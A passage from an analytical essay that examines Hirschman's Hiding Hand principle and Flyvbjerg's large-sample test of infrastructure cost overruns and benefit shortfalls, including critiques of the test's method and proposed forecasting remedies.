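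Suppose the promoters expected $4 million in benefits, twice the expected cost. If the tunnel cost $20 million instead, it would need five times those benefits to break even. The benefits would also have to make up for the delay, since at a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a benefit in 1875 was worth less than a third of the same benefit in 1851.

The tunnel should also be compared with the railway that already existed. Trains had been running between Boston and Albany by a more southerly route since the early 1840s, so the tunnel's benefit is what it saved over that route, including any fall in freight rates from competition between the two lines. Massachusetts, which had taken over the work from the railway company, lost money when it sold the line and tunnel in 1887 for far less than it had spent. The public as a whole may not have lost, because the state's accounts didn't include shippers'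 savings from lower rates. I don't think anyone should cite the tunnel as a proven success without an estimate of those savings.

Ignorance also explains only why Massachusetts started the tunnel. The state kept paying long after the first estimate was obviously hopeless, when it could no longer have believed the tunnel would be cheap.

Hirschman calls Sawyer's ventures "ultimately successful" but omits Sawyer's warning that the study left out the failures. So the historical cases can't make up for the weakness of a sample of survivors, because they also exclude failures.

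### Did Hirschman mislead his readers?

Hirschman privately told the economist Thomas Schelling that the work was "an exploration, an experiment". But in public, according to Flyvbjerg, Hirschman claimed to have found an economic law, ignored the problems of a small sample, and did not disclose his agenda or his preference for successes. Flyvbjerg attributes most of this to optimism rather than deliberate deception, but says Hirschman sometimes entered a "grey area" between the two.

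What Hirschman wrote contradicts part of this charge. He did not hide the sample. His introduction lists all eleven projects in a table and mentions "the smallness of the sample", though he concludes only that he had probably missed some patterns, not that the ones he found might be accidents. Flyvbjerg quotes him as wanting to understand "project behavior in general", but three pages after that phrase, Hirschman wrote that he did not aim to establish general propositions for all projects, because they "would almost certainly be empty".

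On the economic law, Hirschman wrote in his essay, "We may be dealing here with a general principle of action." Flyvbjerg quotes the last four words several times without the "may". He also writes that editing removed the book's caveats from the magazine version. The editing did remove some, including the warning that trouble alone isn't enough to produce a creative response. But two phrases that Flyvbjerg lists as caveats, "very broad" and "up to a point", are still there.

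But Hirschman dropped the caution almost immediately. In the next few lines, he wrote that creativity "always" comes as a surprise and that misjudging a task is the "only way" to bring our creative resources fully into play. Readers had some excuse for thinking this was a law of human behaviour. I find the charge most convincing on what he left out. He knew that many managers thought their projects had failed, and he had accepted Salant's criticism. He should have told his readers both.

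Adelman and Sunstein defended Hirschman in emails to Flyvbjerg in March 2015. Adelman argued that the key word was "principle", as the classical political economists used it, and that Hirschman would have agreed that his principle fails in many cases. Sunstein compared Hirschman to a novelist who notices things others have missed, and called the Hiding Hand "a narrative about a mechanism, not a testable hypothesis".

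Flyvbjerg replied that Hirschman did not see himself that way. In 1994 Hirschman wrote that he would "bristle a bit" when people called him atheoretical, and he listed several theories of his own. Flyvbjerg also pointed out that Sunstein had elsewhere called Hirschman an early behavioural economist, and behavioural economists test hypotheses.

I think Adelman and Sunstein are mostly right about the kind of claim Hirschman was making, but a claim about a mechanism needs evidence too. One good case would be enough to show that the Hiding Hand exists. It would have to show that the planners missed the difficulty, that they would have refused the project if they had seen it, and that the trouble led them to something valuable they wouldn't otherwise have found. The mill and the Uruguayan pastures support the first point fairly well and the third partly. For the second, Hirschman offers only his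 own judgement that planners would "probably" have stayed away. This is a reasonable guess, and a very good one for the Hoosac Tunnel, but the whole benefit of ignorance depends on it.

If the Hiding Hand is only a mechanism, it also can't support Hirschman's advice that underestimating difficulties is "desirable". Whether underestimating them is desirable depends on how often rescues happen and how much they are worth, and he could not have learned either from a few projects that had lasted long enough for him to visit.

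## What is the malevolent hiding hand, and what did the test of 2,062 projects find?

Hirschman's planners underestimate both the difficulties and their own inventiveness, so one mistake can make up for the other. In the malevolent version, planners underestimate the project's costs and overestimate its benefits. The hypothetical ferry that needed dredging and then attracted fewer passengers than planned is a mild case.

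Flyvbjerg and Sunstein add that planners can fail to foresee both the obstacles and whatever will stop people from responding creatively. A paper mill that loses its bamboo can buy pulp elsewhere, but a railway that nobody wants to ride has fewer options because its managers can't move the tracks.

### Hiding fists and evil twins

Paul Streeten, a development economist at Boston University, raised the idea in 1984, before it had its current name, in a published comment on Hirschman's *A Dissenter's Confession*. He asked why the surprises should all be good. People can respond creatively only if they have something to be creative with, and sometimes they don't. He granted that what people learned from the San Lorenzo irrigation scheme had made up for its delays. But the Aswan High Dam held back the rich sediment that the Nile used to leave on Egypt's fields. Egypt then had to use manufactured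 fertiliser, and much of the electricity meant to improve peasants' lives went into making up for the damage. Streeten suggested a "Principle of the Hiding Fist", related to Murphy's law.

Streeten also considered the defence that Hirschman was only pointing out possibilities. He replied, "If my aunt had wheels, she would be an omnibus," and asked whether a minister of transport would find this useful. Thirty years later, Adelman and Sunstein defended Hirschman in much the same way, and Streeten's reply still seems good.

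Robert Picciotto, a vice president of the World Bank, suggested in 1994 that there might be two hiding hands, one for the right situations and one for the wrong ones, in which projects would fail. Ten years earlier, a British aid official, Basil Cracknell, had written that 200 evaluations of his agency's projects gave the Hiding Hand little support, though according to Flyvbjerg he published no figures. Sunstein later wrote of the Hiding Hand's "evil twin". He thought someone could easily write a gloomy companion to Hirschman's book, containing only failures, and that the anthropologist James Scott had more or less done so in *Seeing Like a State*. But a book of failures would have the same weakness as a book of successes, and nobody had yet counted both successes and failures.

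### Why planners would make both mistakes

Flyvbjerg and Sunstein give three causes: ignorance, psychology and power. Ignorance is the simplest, since nobody can foresee all the side effects of a large project, but it doesn't explain much by itself. Planners who were only ignorant should sometimes overestimate costs and underestimate benefits. Psychology and power are needed to explain why they tend to do the opposite.

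The psychological explanation is the planning fallacy. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, describe an experiment in which psychology students, quite late in the year, gave what they considered realistic predictions of how long their honours theses would take. Seventy percent took longer than they had predicted. The average time was 55 days, 22 more than predicted. People make this mistake because they think through the details of their own plan and pay little attention to how similar plans have turned out.

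People also tend to stay too close to a first estimate. In another experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then guessed what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Those who saw a 10 guessed 25 percent, and those who saw a 65 guessed 45 percent. Planners usually start with a plan in which most things go well, then add too little for contingencies.

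The RAND Corporation found both kinds of error when it studied 44 chemical plants that used new processes. The plants cost more than twice their first estimates. A year after start-up, about half produced less than 75 percent of their intended output, and a quarter produced less than 50 percent. The owners were companies such as 3M, du Pont and Texaco, so private companies make these errors too.

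The third cause, power, means strategic misrepresentation. Cities compete for national money, and a project with low projected costs and high projected benefits is more likely to get it. One planner told Flyvbjerg that planners often know a budget is too low but find it hard to tell the councillors, who know that high costs reduce the chances of national funding. In a case like this, the ministry that pays is ignorant of the cost, but the people who drew up the plan know the budget is too low.

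The Sydney Opera House is the famous example. Joe Cahill, the premier of New South Wales, announced a budget of 7 million Australian dollars before an election and had construction start before the drawings were finished. The building opened ten years late and cost 102 million. A later premier said Cahill had told his people to "make such progress that no-one who succeeds me can stop this". The architect's son said the announced budget was an eighth of the real one, and that most of the 1,400 percent overrun was therefore political.

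Motivated reasoning, in which people sincerely come to believe the forecast that suits them, falls between honest error and lying. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein suspect that it plays a large role, and that even the people involved can't always tell which of the three explains their forecast.

Still, Flyvbjerg and colleagues can say where each is more likely by asking whether forecasters get quick, clear feedback and whether they gain anything by being wrong. Weather forecasters learn the next day and have no reason to lie, so they do well. People who start a business with their own money have nobody else to deceive, but they have little practice, so their errors are mostly self-deception. Computer game companies have plenty of practice, but they announce release dates they won't meet in order to discourage people from buying a rival's game. The largest errors occur in projects like a one-off concert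 hall, where the people behind it have little experience to learn from and good reasons to exaggerate.

### "Start digging"

Flyvbjerg's paper opens with Willie Brown's defence of the San Francisco transit terminal, but ends the quotation at "Start digging". A blog post, *An Example* (2013), gives the rest of the sentence: "Start digging a hole and make it so big, there's no alternative" to finding the money to fill it.

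The missing words bring Brown closer to Hirschman in one way, because Hirschman also thought people had to be fully committed before the trouble appeared. But Hirschman expected them to look for a solution, whereas Brown expects them to pay without inventing anything. The extra money doesn't make the terminal more useful than the plan had promised. Brown's argument would apply to a terrible project as well as a good one, provided the hole was big enough.

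Flyvbjerg thinks the Hiding Hand appeals to romantics, who like to see people as creative problem solvers, and to cynics, who want to get projects started. He counts Hirschman among the romantics and Brown among the cynics, and he doesn't blame Hirschman for what others do with the idea. He calls Brown's argument the oldest and most common justification for low estimates, so politicians probably didn't need Hirschman to think of it, but in Flyvbjerg's view Hirschman gave them a respectable theory.

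### Where the 2,062 projects came from

Flyvbjerg and his colleagues had spent 20 years building the database he used for the test. No statistical agency collects such figures, so they gathered them project by project from accounts, auditors' data, questionnaires, interviews and other studies. They rejected about a quarter of the cost figures and half of the benefit figures because their quality was too poor. The remaining projects were of eight types, in 104 countries, and dated from 1927 to 2013.

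Flyvbjerg included every project for which he could get usable figures, so the sample isn't random. He thinks this makes the results look better than they should, because well-managed projects are more likely to keep records and the owners of bad ones often don't release theirs. That is plausible, but nobody can check it against the projects that left no records.

Ideally one would compare all the costs and benefits over a project's whole life, but such figures hardly ever exist. Flyvbjerg therefore followed the usual convention of measuring costs by the cost of construction and benefits by use in the first year, such as the traffic on a road or the electricity from a power plant. The benefit ratio compares actual use with expected use rather than monetary benefits, so it can miss harm that a project causes. In Streeten's example of the Aswan dam, much of the electricity went into repairing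 the harm the dam had done, but the benefit ratio would still be 1.00 if the dam produced all the electricity its planners had promised.

Flyvbjerg had two answers to people who thought the first year was too early to judge. First, where figures for later years exist, projects that start below their forecast tend to stay below it. More than five years after the Channel Tunnel opened, it had only 45 percent of the train passengers forecast for its opening year. Second, any gains a new line brings in property values or local business should be roughly proportional to traffic, so a forecast that exaggerated the traffic will have exaggerated those gains too.

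To make Hirschman's essay testable, he took it to claim that when costs are higher than estimated, benefits typically exceed their own estimate by even more. If that is right, the average benefit ratio should be higher than the average cost ratio. Hirschman's defenders dispute this reading, but anyone can check whether its prediction holds.

### The results

| Type of project | Projects with cost figures | Average cost ratio | Projects with benefit figures | Average benefit ratio |
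|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dams | 243 | 1.96 | 84 | 0.89 |
| Bus rapid transit | 6 | 1.41 | 4 | 0.42 |
| Rail | 264 | 1.40 | 74 | 0.66 |
| Tunnels | 48 | 1.36 | 23 | 0.81 |
| Power plants | 100 | 1.36 | 23 | 0.94 |
| Buildings | 24 | 1.36 | 20 | 0.99 |
| Bridges | 49 | 1.32 | 26 | 0.96 |
| Roads | 869 | 1.24 | 532 | 0.96 |
| All | 1,603 | 1.39 | 786 | 0.9 |

On average, every type of project cost more than planned and delivered smaller benefits. Dams cost nearly twice their estimates. Railways cost 40 percent more than planned and carried about a third fewer passengers. Flyvbjerg checked the gap between costs and benefits with a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the ratios and shows whether one group tends to rank above the other. For the whole sample, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The result was weakest for tunnels, where the probability was 15 in 1,000.

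If Hirschman meant that benefits usually exceed costs, he was wrong about projects like these. Flyvbjerg stresses that Hirschman got even the direction wrong, because on average the projects brought no unexpected benefit.

These averages combine project types with very different results. Roads supply over half of the cost figures and two-thirds of the benefit figures, and road traffic forecasts were quite accurate, only 4 percent too high on average. The double disappointment is much clearer for railways. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argued in 2009 that rail promoters have more reason to exaggerate because rail projects often compete with each other for national grants, while highway agencies usually get a block of money to spend on roads. There are also more roads to learn from. In a study of 234 rail and road projects, deliberately slanted forecasts were among the stated main causes of error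 for 25 percent of the rail projects and none of the road projects. The 25 percent may be too low, since some people presumably didn't admit to slanting their forecasts.

If costs are 1.39 times the estimate and benefits are 0.9 times, the planned benefit-cost ratio was about 54 percent too high. A project that promised $1.30 in benefits for each dollar of cost would deliver about 84 cents, while one that promised $2 would deliver about $1.30 and still be worth building. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein write that planners typically overestimate the ratio by 50 to 200 percent, depending on the type of project. The averages in the table suggest an overestimate below 50 percent for half of the types, from about 29 percent for roads to 45 percent for power plants, and well over 100 percent for railways and dams. These calculations are rough because the cost and benefit averages mostly come from different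 projects.

That last problem also affects the main test. The database has cost figures for 1,603 projects and benefit figures for 786, but only 327 projects have both. For the other 1,735, nobody can tell whether an overrun came with a large or small benefit. Flyvbjerg therefore reran the test on those 327 projects with both figures and got much the same result, with an average cost ratio of 1.53 and an average benefit ratio of 0.89.

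### How many projects were benevolent?

Only the 327 projects can show which hand is more common. Flyvbjerg counted a project as benevolent if its benefit ratio was higher than its cost ratio, and as malevolent if it was lower. By this rule, the ferry that found freight is benevolent, with a benefit ratio of 1.50 and a cost ratio of 1.40, and the ferry with few passengers is malevolent.

In *World Development*, Flyvbjerg reported that the malevolent hand was at work in 80 percent of projects, or four for every benevolent case. In *Social Research*, Flyvbjerg and Sunstein reported 78 percent, or 3.5 to 1. The difference is about seven projects and may only be rounding. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein concluded that Hirschman had described a special case, and that only the malevolent hand is common enough to be called a principle.

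Although only 22 percent of the projects fit the benevolent hiding hand, underestimating difficulty could still help on balance if those projects gained more than the others lost. Flyvbjerg tested this and found that the malevolent hand had the larger net effect. The probability of such a result by chance was 1 in 1,000.

This is useful but not conclusive, because he used another Mann-Whitney test, which works with ranks. A project with ten times its expected benefit would rank first, and so would one with three times, if no other project did better. The averages for the 327 projects are more informative. The average benefit ratio was 0.64 below the average cost ratio, so the shortfalls must add up to more than the gains if every project counts equally. But the ratios ignore size, so a short tram line counts as much as an enormous dam. To know whether the successes paid for the failures,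 one would need to add up the actual amounts of money.

### Did planners get better with practice?

Hirschman wanted planners to stop relying on the Hiding Hand once they had learned to judge risks. Flyvbjerg took this to mean that cost overruns and benefit shortfalls should shrink over the years, and he looked for that trend.

Flyvbjerg found no improvement over time in the cost ratio across 1,271 projects that opened between 1927 and 2011, but among the 327 projects with both cost and benefit figures, it fell by about 0.5 percent a year. The benefit ratio worsened across 625 projects, falling by about 0.5 percent a year, enough to turn a ratio of 1.00 into 0.78 after fifty years, but it didn't change among the 327.

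Flyvbjerg concluded that planners had not learned, relying on the larger samples because they contain more information. That choice is reasonable, but the results are more mixed than his conclusion suggests. After 1980, the gap between benefits and costs was narrowing among the 327 projects, though so slowly that it would take 74 years to close. By project type, cost overruns were getting worse for dams and better for railways. Benefit ratios were falling for roads, rising for power plants and showing no clear trend for the rest. Since most of the benefit figures come from roads, the overall decline may largely reflect the decline for roads.

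Hirschman was also thinking of planners who had been through a difficult project themselves. A trend over eighty years mostly compares different planners. It can show that the profession as a whole hasn't improved much, but a ministry that got through one hard project may still have handled the next one better.

### The exceptions

Neither paper denies that the benevolent hand exists. Flyvbjerg gave two examples from his own data. The Karlsruhe–Bretten light railway in Germany cost 78 percent more than estimated, but its benefits were 158 percent higher than estimated. The Great Belt bridge in Denmark cost 45 percent more than estimated, and its benefits were 90 percent higher. He said that more examples would be easy to find, but that collecting only these would repeat Hirschman's mistake.

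These projects did better than their planners expected, but the ratios don't show why. As with Sawyer's canals, the extra traffic might have come even if the bridge had been built on budget.

The other exception is regulation, which Sunstein knew from working in the Obama White House. When a government tells companies to pollute less, the companies sometimes find a cheaper way to comply than anyone had predicted. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein count this as a benevolent hiding hand in some important contexts, though they admit it isn't quite Hirschman's mechanism. It is rather different, because the regulators overestimated the cost and would have been keener to go ahead if they had known the truth. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein say the malevolent kind is about as common in regulation, and they warn officials against adopting a rule that looks impossibly expensive in the hope that somebody will invent a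 way to meet it.

### What they would do about it

Flyvbjerg and Sunstein think it is bad policy to approve a project in the hope that creativity will save it. They want better forecasts, and they know that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis can be as biased as the people who commission it. In a 2015 draft they called such biased estimates "worse than worthless", because decision makers who rely on them think they are well informed. They still wanted to improve cost-benefit analysis rather than abandon it. American regulators seem to do it fairly well. The existing studies are small, but they show errors in both directions and no consistent bias. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein attribute this partly to the analysts' technical skill and partly to their being well insulated from politics but still accountable to the public.

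They mainly propose giving forecasters "skin in the game" by rewarding those who turn out to be right and punishing those who don't, even if only through informal approval and disapproval. They also want outside experts and the public to examine the forecasts. According to the published abstract, the bias can be removed and kept out only if decision makers, planners and forecasters are held accountable.

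The 2009 article has more detailed suggestions, including *reference class forecasting*, which means estimating a project's outcome from the record of similar completed projects. Forecasters only need to know how wrong estimates for such projects have usually been, so they don't have to work out what will go wrong with the new one. The British transport department used this method to correct cost estimates. If a road's promoters estimated £100 million and the department would accept an even chance of an overrun, it added 15 percent and budgeted £115 million. If it would accept only a one-in-five chance, it added 32 percent. For a railway, it added 40 percent even when it would accept an even chance.

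Flyvbjerg and colleagues also wanted the people who propose a project to pay for part of any overrun, and private lenders to put up at least a third of the capital without a government guarantee. They would consider criminal penalties for the most misleading forecasts. Requiring approval for more money is not enough. The law for the Sydney Opera House required parliament to approve every 10 percent increase in the budget, but that didn't stop people from underestimating the cost.

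These remedies would also catch some of the mistakes Hirschman described. Forecasters who lose money or reputation for being wrong in either direction have a reason not to underrate benefits. The benefits of completed projects also already include whatever their managers improvised, so a planner who uses that record only needs to know how much new ideas have usually been worth, without predicting the ideas themselves, which Hirschman thought impossible. The method needs a good number of similar projects, including abandoned ones, and it helps least when a project is the first of its kind.

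## Does that test measure what Hirschman claimed?

The claim that extra benefits "typically" outweigh cost overruns is Flyvbjerg's wording. He put it together from several passages in Hirschman's book to have a claim he could test, and he and Sunstein admit that this took "a degree of extrapolation".

Part of the extrapolation is fair. Flyvbjerg measured difficulties by costs and problem-solving ability by benefits, and Hirschman had made both connections himself. Near the end of the essay he wrote of "difficulties (i.e., costs)", and he had replaced Sawyer's underestimated benefits with planners' doubts about their own problem-solving ability. But Hirschman was much vaguer about how often rescues happen and how large they are.

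### What Hirschman wrote about success

In the book, Hirschman wrote that people "typically" take on new tasks because they wrongly suppose that there is no challenge. In the magazine version, they are only "apt to" do so, and in the next sentence he added that those who get stuck with unexpected difficulties attack them and "sometimes even succeed". Flyvbjerg argued in 2018 that "typically" means more often than not, so testing the claim requires counting. He is right, but that would mean counting how many people start projects because they underestimate the difficulty, not how many of those projects turn out well.

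Flyvbjerg based the outcome part of his test on Hirschman's remark that the search for solutions "often made [the project] particularly valuable". But "often" here refers to at most two of Hirschman's three main cases, so the remark is not a claim about projects in general.

Hirschman also didn't say that the gain has to be larger than the trouble. He wanted planners to underestimate their difficulties and their creativity "to a roughly similar extent", and he called it "silly" to expect that an overlooked substitute will always make up for a shortage. The essay comes closest to Flyvbjerg's version in a line from Sawyer, who said that in ventures he had picked because they succeeded, the error about costs "was at least offset" by an error about demand.

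Hirschman did make one tentative claim about frequency. He wrote that disappointments are inevitable early in a country's development and that "survival is a feat", and suggested that the Hiding Hand had perhaps been at work in a large number of the ventures that do survive. This can be true even if rescues are rare. Suppose 100 projects run into serious unforeseen difficulties and people rescue 20 of them, while ten other projects succeed without much trouble. Two-thirds of the successes are then rescues, although 80 of the 100 troubled projects failed. Hirschman also allowed that the survivors' financial success might be unremarkable.

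The phrase "general principle of action" gives Flyvbjerg more support. Hirschman clearly thought the Hiding Hand operates widely, in rich countries as well as poor ones. But he also described it as "a way of inducing action through error", so he seems to have meant a general principle about how people come to act. Thiel and Grabher summarise the principle similarly in *Abolish, Accept, Apply* (2023).

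However, Hirschman called it "desirable" to underestimate difficulties and wrote that the Hiding Hand hides them "beneficially". A reader could reasonably take this to mean that the projects that are rescued make up for those that fail. Flyvbjerg's data are therefore relevant to Hirschman's advice, even though Hirschman never claimed that most troubled projects recover.

### A project can fail the test and still pay

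Suppose a city plans a road that should cost $100 million and bring benefits worth $250 million. The road ends up costing $140 million and bringing $225 million in benefits. Its ratios of actual to estimated cost and benefit are therefore 1.40 and 0.90, close to Flyvbjerg's averages for all projects. Since the benefit ratio is lower than the cost ratio, Flyvbjerg would count the road as a case of the malevolent hiding hand. But the city is still $85 million better off for having built it.

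The errors matter because the city expected to gain $150 million and, with better forecasts, might have found a better use for the money. But the road was worth building, so counting it as a malevolent case doesn't show that the city should have rejected it.

A project's benefits still exceed its costs after both errors if its planned benefit-cost ratio is higher than the cost ratio divided by the benefit ratio. For this road, that break-even figure is 1.40 divided by 0.90, or about 1.56, which is below the planned 2.5. The table gives the break-even figure for each type of project, calculated from Flyvbjerg's averages. The last column shows how many projects of that type Flyvbjerg and Sunstein counted as malevolent, out of the 327 with figures for both costs and benefits.

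| Type of project | Planned benefit-cost ratio needed to break even | Share counted as malevolent |
|---|---|---|
| Bus rapid transit | 3.36 | 100% |
| Dams | 2.20 | 82% |
| Rail | 2.12 | 83% |
| Tunnels | 1.68 | 79% |
| Power plants | 1.45 | 74% |
| Bridges | 1.38 | 62% |
| Buildings | 1.37 | 72% |
| Roads | 1.29 | 75% |
| All | 1.54 | 78% |

The share of "malevolent" projects is fairly similar for roads and dams, but average errors affect the two differently. If a road and a dam were each planned to return two dollars of benefits for every dollar of cost, the road's benefits would still comfortably exceed its costs after average errors, while the dam's would fall short. A transport ministry that knows three-quarters of roads are "malevolent" therefore knows very little about whether it has been building the wrong ones. To judge that, it would need the planned benefit-cost ratios, which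 neither paper reports.

These break-even figures are rough because the cost and benefit averages come mostly from different projects, and the break-even point depends on how cost overruns and benefit shortfalls are paired. For example, two projects might have cost ratios of 1.0 and 2.0 and benefit ratios of 1.0 and 0.5. If the project that stays on budget also delivers its full benefits, it breaks even at a planned benefit-cost ratio of 1.0, and the other needs 4.0. If it delivers only half its benefits, both projects need 2.0. The averages are the same in both cases. For the 327 projects with both cost and benefit figures, the break-even point is about 1.72, somewhat worse than for the whole sample.

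A project with a very high planned ratio isn't necessarily safe, because a promoter who exaggerates a lot will produce a high planned ratio and then larger errors than average. So the break-even rule can show that a project with known errors was worth building, but a city can't use it to determine that a promised ratio of 2.5 is enough.

Flyvbjerg and Sunstein also used a stricter test than their own account of Hirschman requires. They take him to mean that net benefits end up at least as high as planned, even when costs are unexpectedly high. If the road costs $140 million, it needs benefits of $290 million, a benefit ratio of 1.16, to gain the planned $150 million. Their test counts the road as benevolent only if its benefit ratio is above 1.40, which would mean benefits of more than $350 million and a gain of more than $210 million. At a benefit ratio of 1.30, the road would gain more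 in dollars than planned and still count as malevolent.

This happens because comparing the two ratios shows whether the benefit-cost ratio rose or fell, not whether the net gain did. If a project's promised benefits exceeded its promised costs, its benefits can rise by a smaller percentage than its costs without reducing the net gain in dollars. The averages still contradict Hirschman, since the average benefit ratio was below 1 for every type of project. But some of the 78 percent may have delivered at least the net gain their planners promised.

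The rule also doesn't require a project to have run into difficulty. A project that came in 10 percent under budget with benefits 5 percent below forecast counts as benevolent, although its planners had overestimated the costs. In Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's table, a project that met both forecasts exactly would count as malevolent because they put ties in that category, though exact ties are probably rare. Neither project had a hidden difficulty that raised its cost, so neither belongs in a test of the Hiding Hand.

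### Would the true cost have stopped the project?

Hirschman's argument works only if an honest forecast would have stopped the project, and an overrun alone can't show that. Suppose the same road cost $140 million but brought $375 million in benefits. The benefit ratio is 1.50, so the project counts as benevolent. But a city that had known the true cost, and still expected only $250 million in benefits, would have built the road anyway.

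Suppose instead that the city had expected the road to cost $100 million and bring benefits of only $130 million. The cost again rises to $140 million, but the benefits reach $156 million. With an accurate cost estimate, the city would not have built the road and would have missed a gain of $16 million. This is what Hirschman had in mind, provided that the extra benefits came from people's response to the difficulties. But Flyvbjerg would count the project as malevolent, because its benefit ratio is 1.20 and its cost ratio is 1.40.

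The same problem affects the two successes that Flyvbjerg took from his own data. The Great Belt bridge cost 45 percent more than estimated, so a correct estimate would have made it look like a bad investment only if its planned benefit-cost ratio was below 1.45. For the Karlsruhe–Bretten light railway, the threshold is 1.78. Flyvbjerg doesn't give the planned ratio for either project, so readers can't tell from his paper whether they are examples of useful ignorance or just good luck.

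Flyvbjerg thinks his test does cover the decision. He quotes a line from the book in which costs are underestimated and "investment decisions activated in consequence", and argues that this is easy to check because the decisions either were activated or were not. But his database contains only projects that somebody decided to build, so it includes no decisions against building. Hirschman's "in consequence" means that the low estimate caused the decision. Checking that would require knowing how close the planners came to refusing, or finding similar projects that other planners turned down after a more honest estimate.

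A low estimate may not mean that the planners were ignorant. Difficulties can be unknown, known only to some people, or suspected by planners who would rather not look into them. The two kinds of hiding hand don't distinguish these cases, because they differ only in how the project ends. The cost ratio doesn't distinguish them either, since a budget that is 40 percent too low gives a ratio of about 1.67 whether the planners were mistaken or lying.

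### Solutions that don't show up in the ratios

Flyvbjerg agrees with Hirschman that the ability to solve unforeseen problems matters more to a large project than even the best plan. He thinks Hirschman's main error was to assume that this ability will appear when people need it, "instead of making this a question for empirical test". But Flyvbjerg's own test doesn't measure problem-solving separately.

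Ika argued in 2018 that Flyvbjerg had tested a straw man by leaving out Hirschman's ideas about difficulties and problem-solving abilities. Flyvbjerg replied that the cost and benefit figures reflect both, because difficulties raise costs or reduce benefits and good solutions do the opposite. For example, a solution might lower costs through a cheaper way of building or increase benefits by attracting more users.

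This is true, but it causes a problem for the test. Suppose engineers expect to dig a tunnel for $100 million and hit rock that would double the cost. They invent a new way of drilling and finish for $120 million, and the tunnel carries exactly the traffic forecast. Their invention saved $80 million, but the cost ratio is 1.20 and the benefit ratio is 1.00, so the tunnel counts as malevolent. On Flyvbjerg's own account, some solutions reduce the overrun, and his test would record those as smaller overruns instead of rescues.

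Extra benefits can also arise without creativity, as they did with the extra traffic on Sawyer's canals. So Ika was right that Flyvbjerg's version is weaker than Hirschman's, although "straw man" is too strong. Flyvbjerg tested what would follow if rescues were common and showed up mainly as extra benefits. The averages are good evidence that this isn't so for projects like these, but they can't show how often people found a creative solution.

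Ika also wrote that the Hiding Hand fits well with optimism bias. Flyvbjerg thought this must be an oversight, because optimistic planners overestimate benefits and Hirschman's planners underestimate them. But the two ideas conflict only if a project's forecast benefits are the same thing as the planner's ability to solve problems, an assumption that simplifies a statistical test but describes planners poorly.

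### The first year is too early for Hirschman's best-known case

Hirschman's mechanism depends on trouble coming late, but Flyvbjerg measured benefits in the first year of use, or in the nearest later year with figures. For the Karnaphuli paper mill, that would mean its output around 1953, years before the bamboo flowered. The data would have included neither the crisis nor the managers' search for new materials. At Owen Falls, first-year figures would have left out the customers the electricity board found later.

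Flyvbjerg's defence, that early shortfalls usually last, works well for the averages. For the average benefit ratio to catch up with the average cost ratio, use would have to grow from 0.90 to 1.39 times the forecast, a 54 percent increase on top of the growth planners had expected. For railways it would have to more than double. It seems very unlikely that late rescues happened on that scale without anyone noticing.

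Flyvbjerg's claim that shortfalls "tend" to last is a weaker defence of the 80 percent figure, because a minority of projects could still get into trouble after several years and come out better than planned. Those are the projects Hirschman cared about. Some of them would be enough to support his claim that the Hiding Hand exists, but he would need many more to support his advice.

Measuring a project over its whole life, as Ika wanted, wouldn't necessarily support Hirschman's claim either. It would count late rescues, but also late failures and the cost of dealing with them. At the paper mill, it would include the expensive imported pulp and the losses of recent decades as well as the new sources of bamboo.

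### Do wider benefits change the result?

In *The Hiding Hand*, Room objects that Flyvbjerg dismissed Hirschman too quickly and should have considered more of his work. Flyvbjerg's reply quotes Room's appeal to "dynamic linkages" and a "wider development calculus". These terms mean roughly that a project can have benefits that don't appear in its own accounts, by stimulating other industries or teaching people things. Ika made a similar point about unintended effects.

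Flyvbjerg answered by citing a 2017 review of transport projects, written by Roger Vickerman, an expert on these wider effects. Where the effects exist and are positive, they typically add 10 to 20 percent to a project's benefits. Some regions may gain at the expense of others, and part of the supposed gain may be direct benefits counted twice. Vickerman found that wider effects are likely to make an otherwise unjustified project worth building only in "very particular cases".

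Even a generous allowance for wider benefits would not overturn the averages. If planners had left these benefits out of their forecasts entirely, and counting them raised the actual benefits by 20 percent, the average benefit ratio would rise from 0.90 to 1.08, still far below the average cost ratio of 1.39. Flyvbjerg is also right that Room and Ika should have offered some evidence about the size of these effects if they wanted the effects to decide the matter.

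But Vickerman was studying transport, and most of the wider effects Hirschman described were of another kind, such as the training of officials at San Lorenzo or Uruguayan farmers' greater willingness to experiment. We wouldn't expect such gains to be proportional to traffic or to first-year water deliveries. They might be much larger than 20 percent in a few projects and zero in most. Flyvbjerg's evidence makes it unreasonable to assume that they are large enough to justify the average project, but it doesn't measure them.

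### Can a large sample test an idea like this?

Lepenies thought the method was wrong from the start. He described the Hiding Hand as an unconscious tendency among project managers, who begin by believing they are ready for every difficulty, overlook some, and then have to deal with them. On this reading, the Hiding Hand doesn't predict success, so no number of failed projects could refute it.

Flyvbjerg replied that Lepenies had confused two uses of theory. Hirschman disliked theories that prescribe how to run a society, but he was happy to propose explanatory ones, and the Hiding Hand is one of those. Flyvbjerg also pointed out that Lepenies took the paper mill's success at face value, while Ika called the mill a disaster. He added that Ika accepts that the principle is testable, having believed the opposite until he began writing his rejoinder.

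Disagreement among critics doesn't prove much, since one of them may be right. The distinction between explaining and prescribing is more useful, but it fits the Hiding Hand less neatly than Flyvbjerg suggests. When Hirschman wrote that it is "desirable" to underestimate difficulties, he was prescribing, even if he wanted planners to outgrow it. This also weakens Lepenies's defence. Close study of a few projects can show how a rescue happens in a way that a large sample of ratios can't. But anyone who recommends ignorance to planners should know how often it harms them, which requires counting outcomes across many projects.

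Room made the related complaint that Flyvbjerg treats theories as hypotheses to check against large datasets. Flyvbjerg answered that his paper defines a theory as any idea that explains a situation, and that he used numbers because testing Hirschman's own claims required them. He is right about his definition but less convincing about the claims, because testing the sentence with "typically" in it requires counting motives, and he counted results.

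Two years later, Kreiner (2020), in *Conflicting Notions of a Project*, argued that the quarrel comes from two different ideas of what a project is. In his view, project management relies on a narrow notion that lets people learn from experience only what they already know. At San Lorenzo, the years Peru spent reconsidering the scheme were a delay if a project is only a promise to deliver certain things at a certain price, but if it is also a way to find out what is worth delivering, some of that reconsidering may have been the most useful work anyone did on the scheme.

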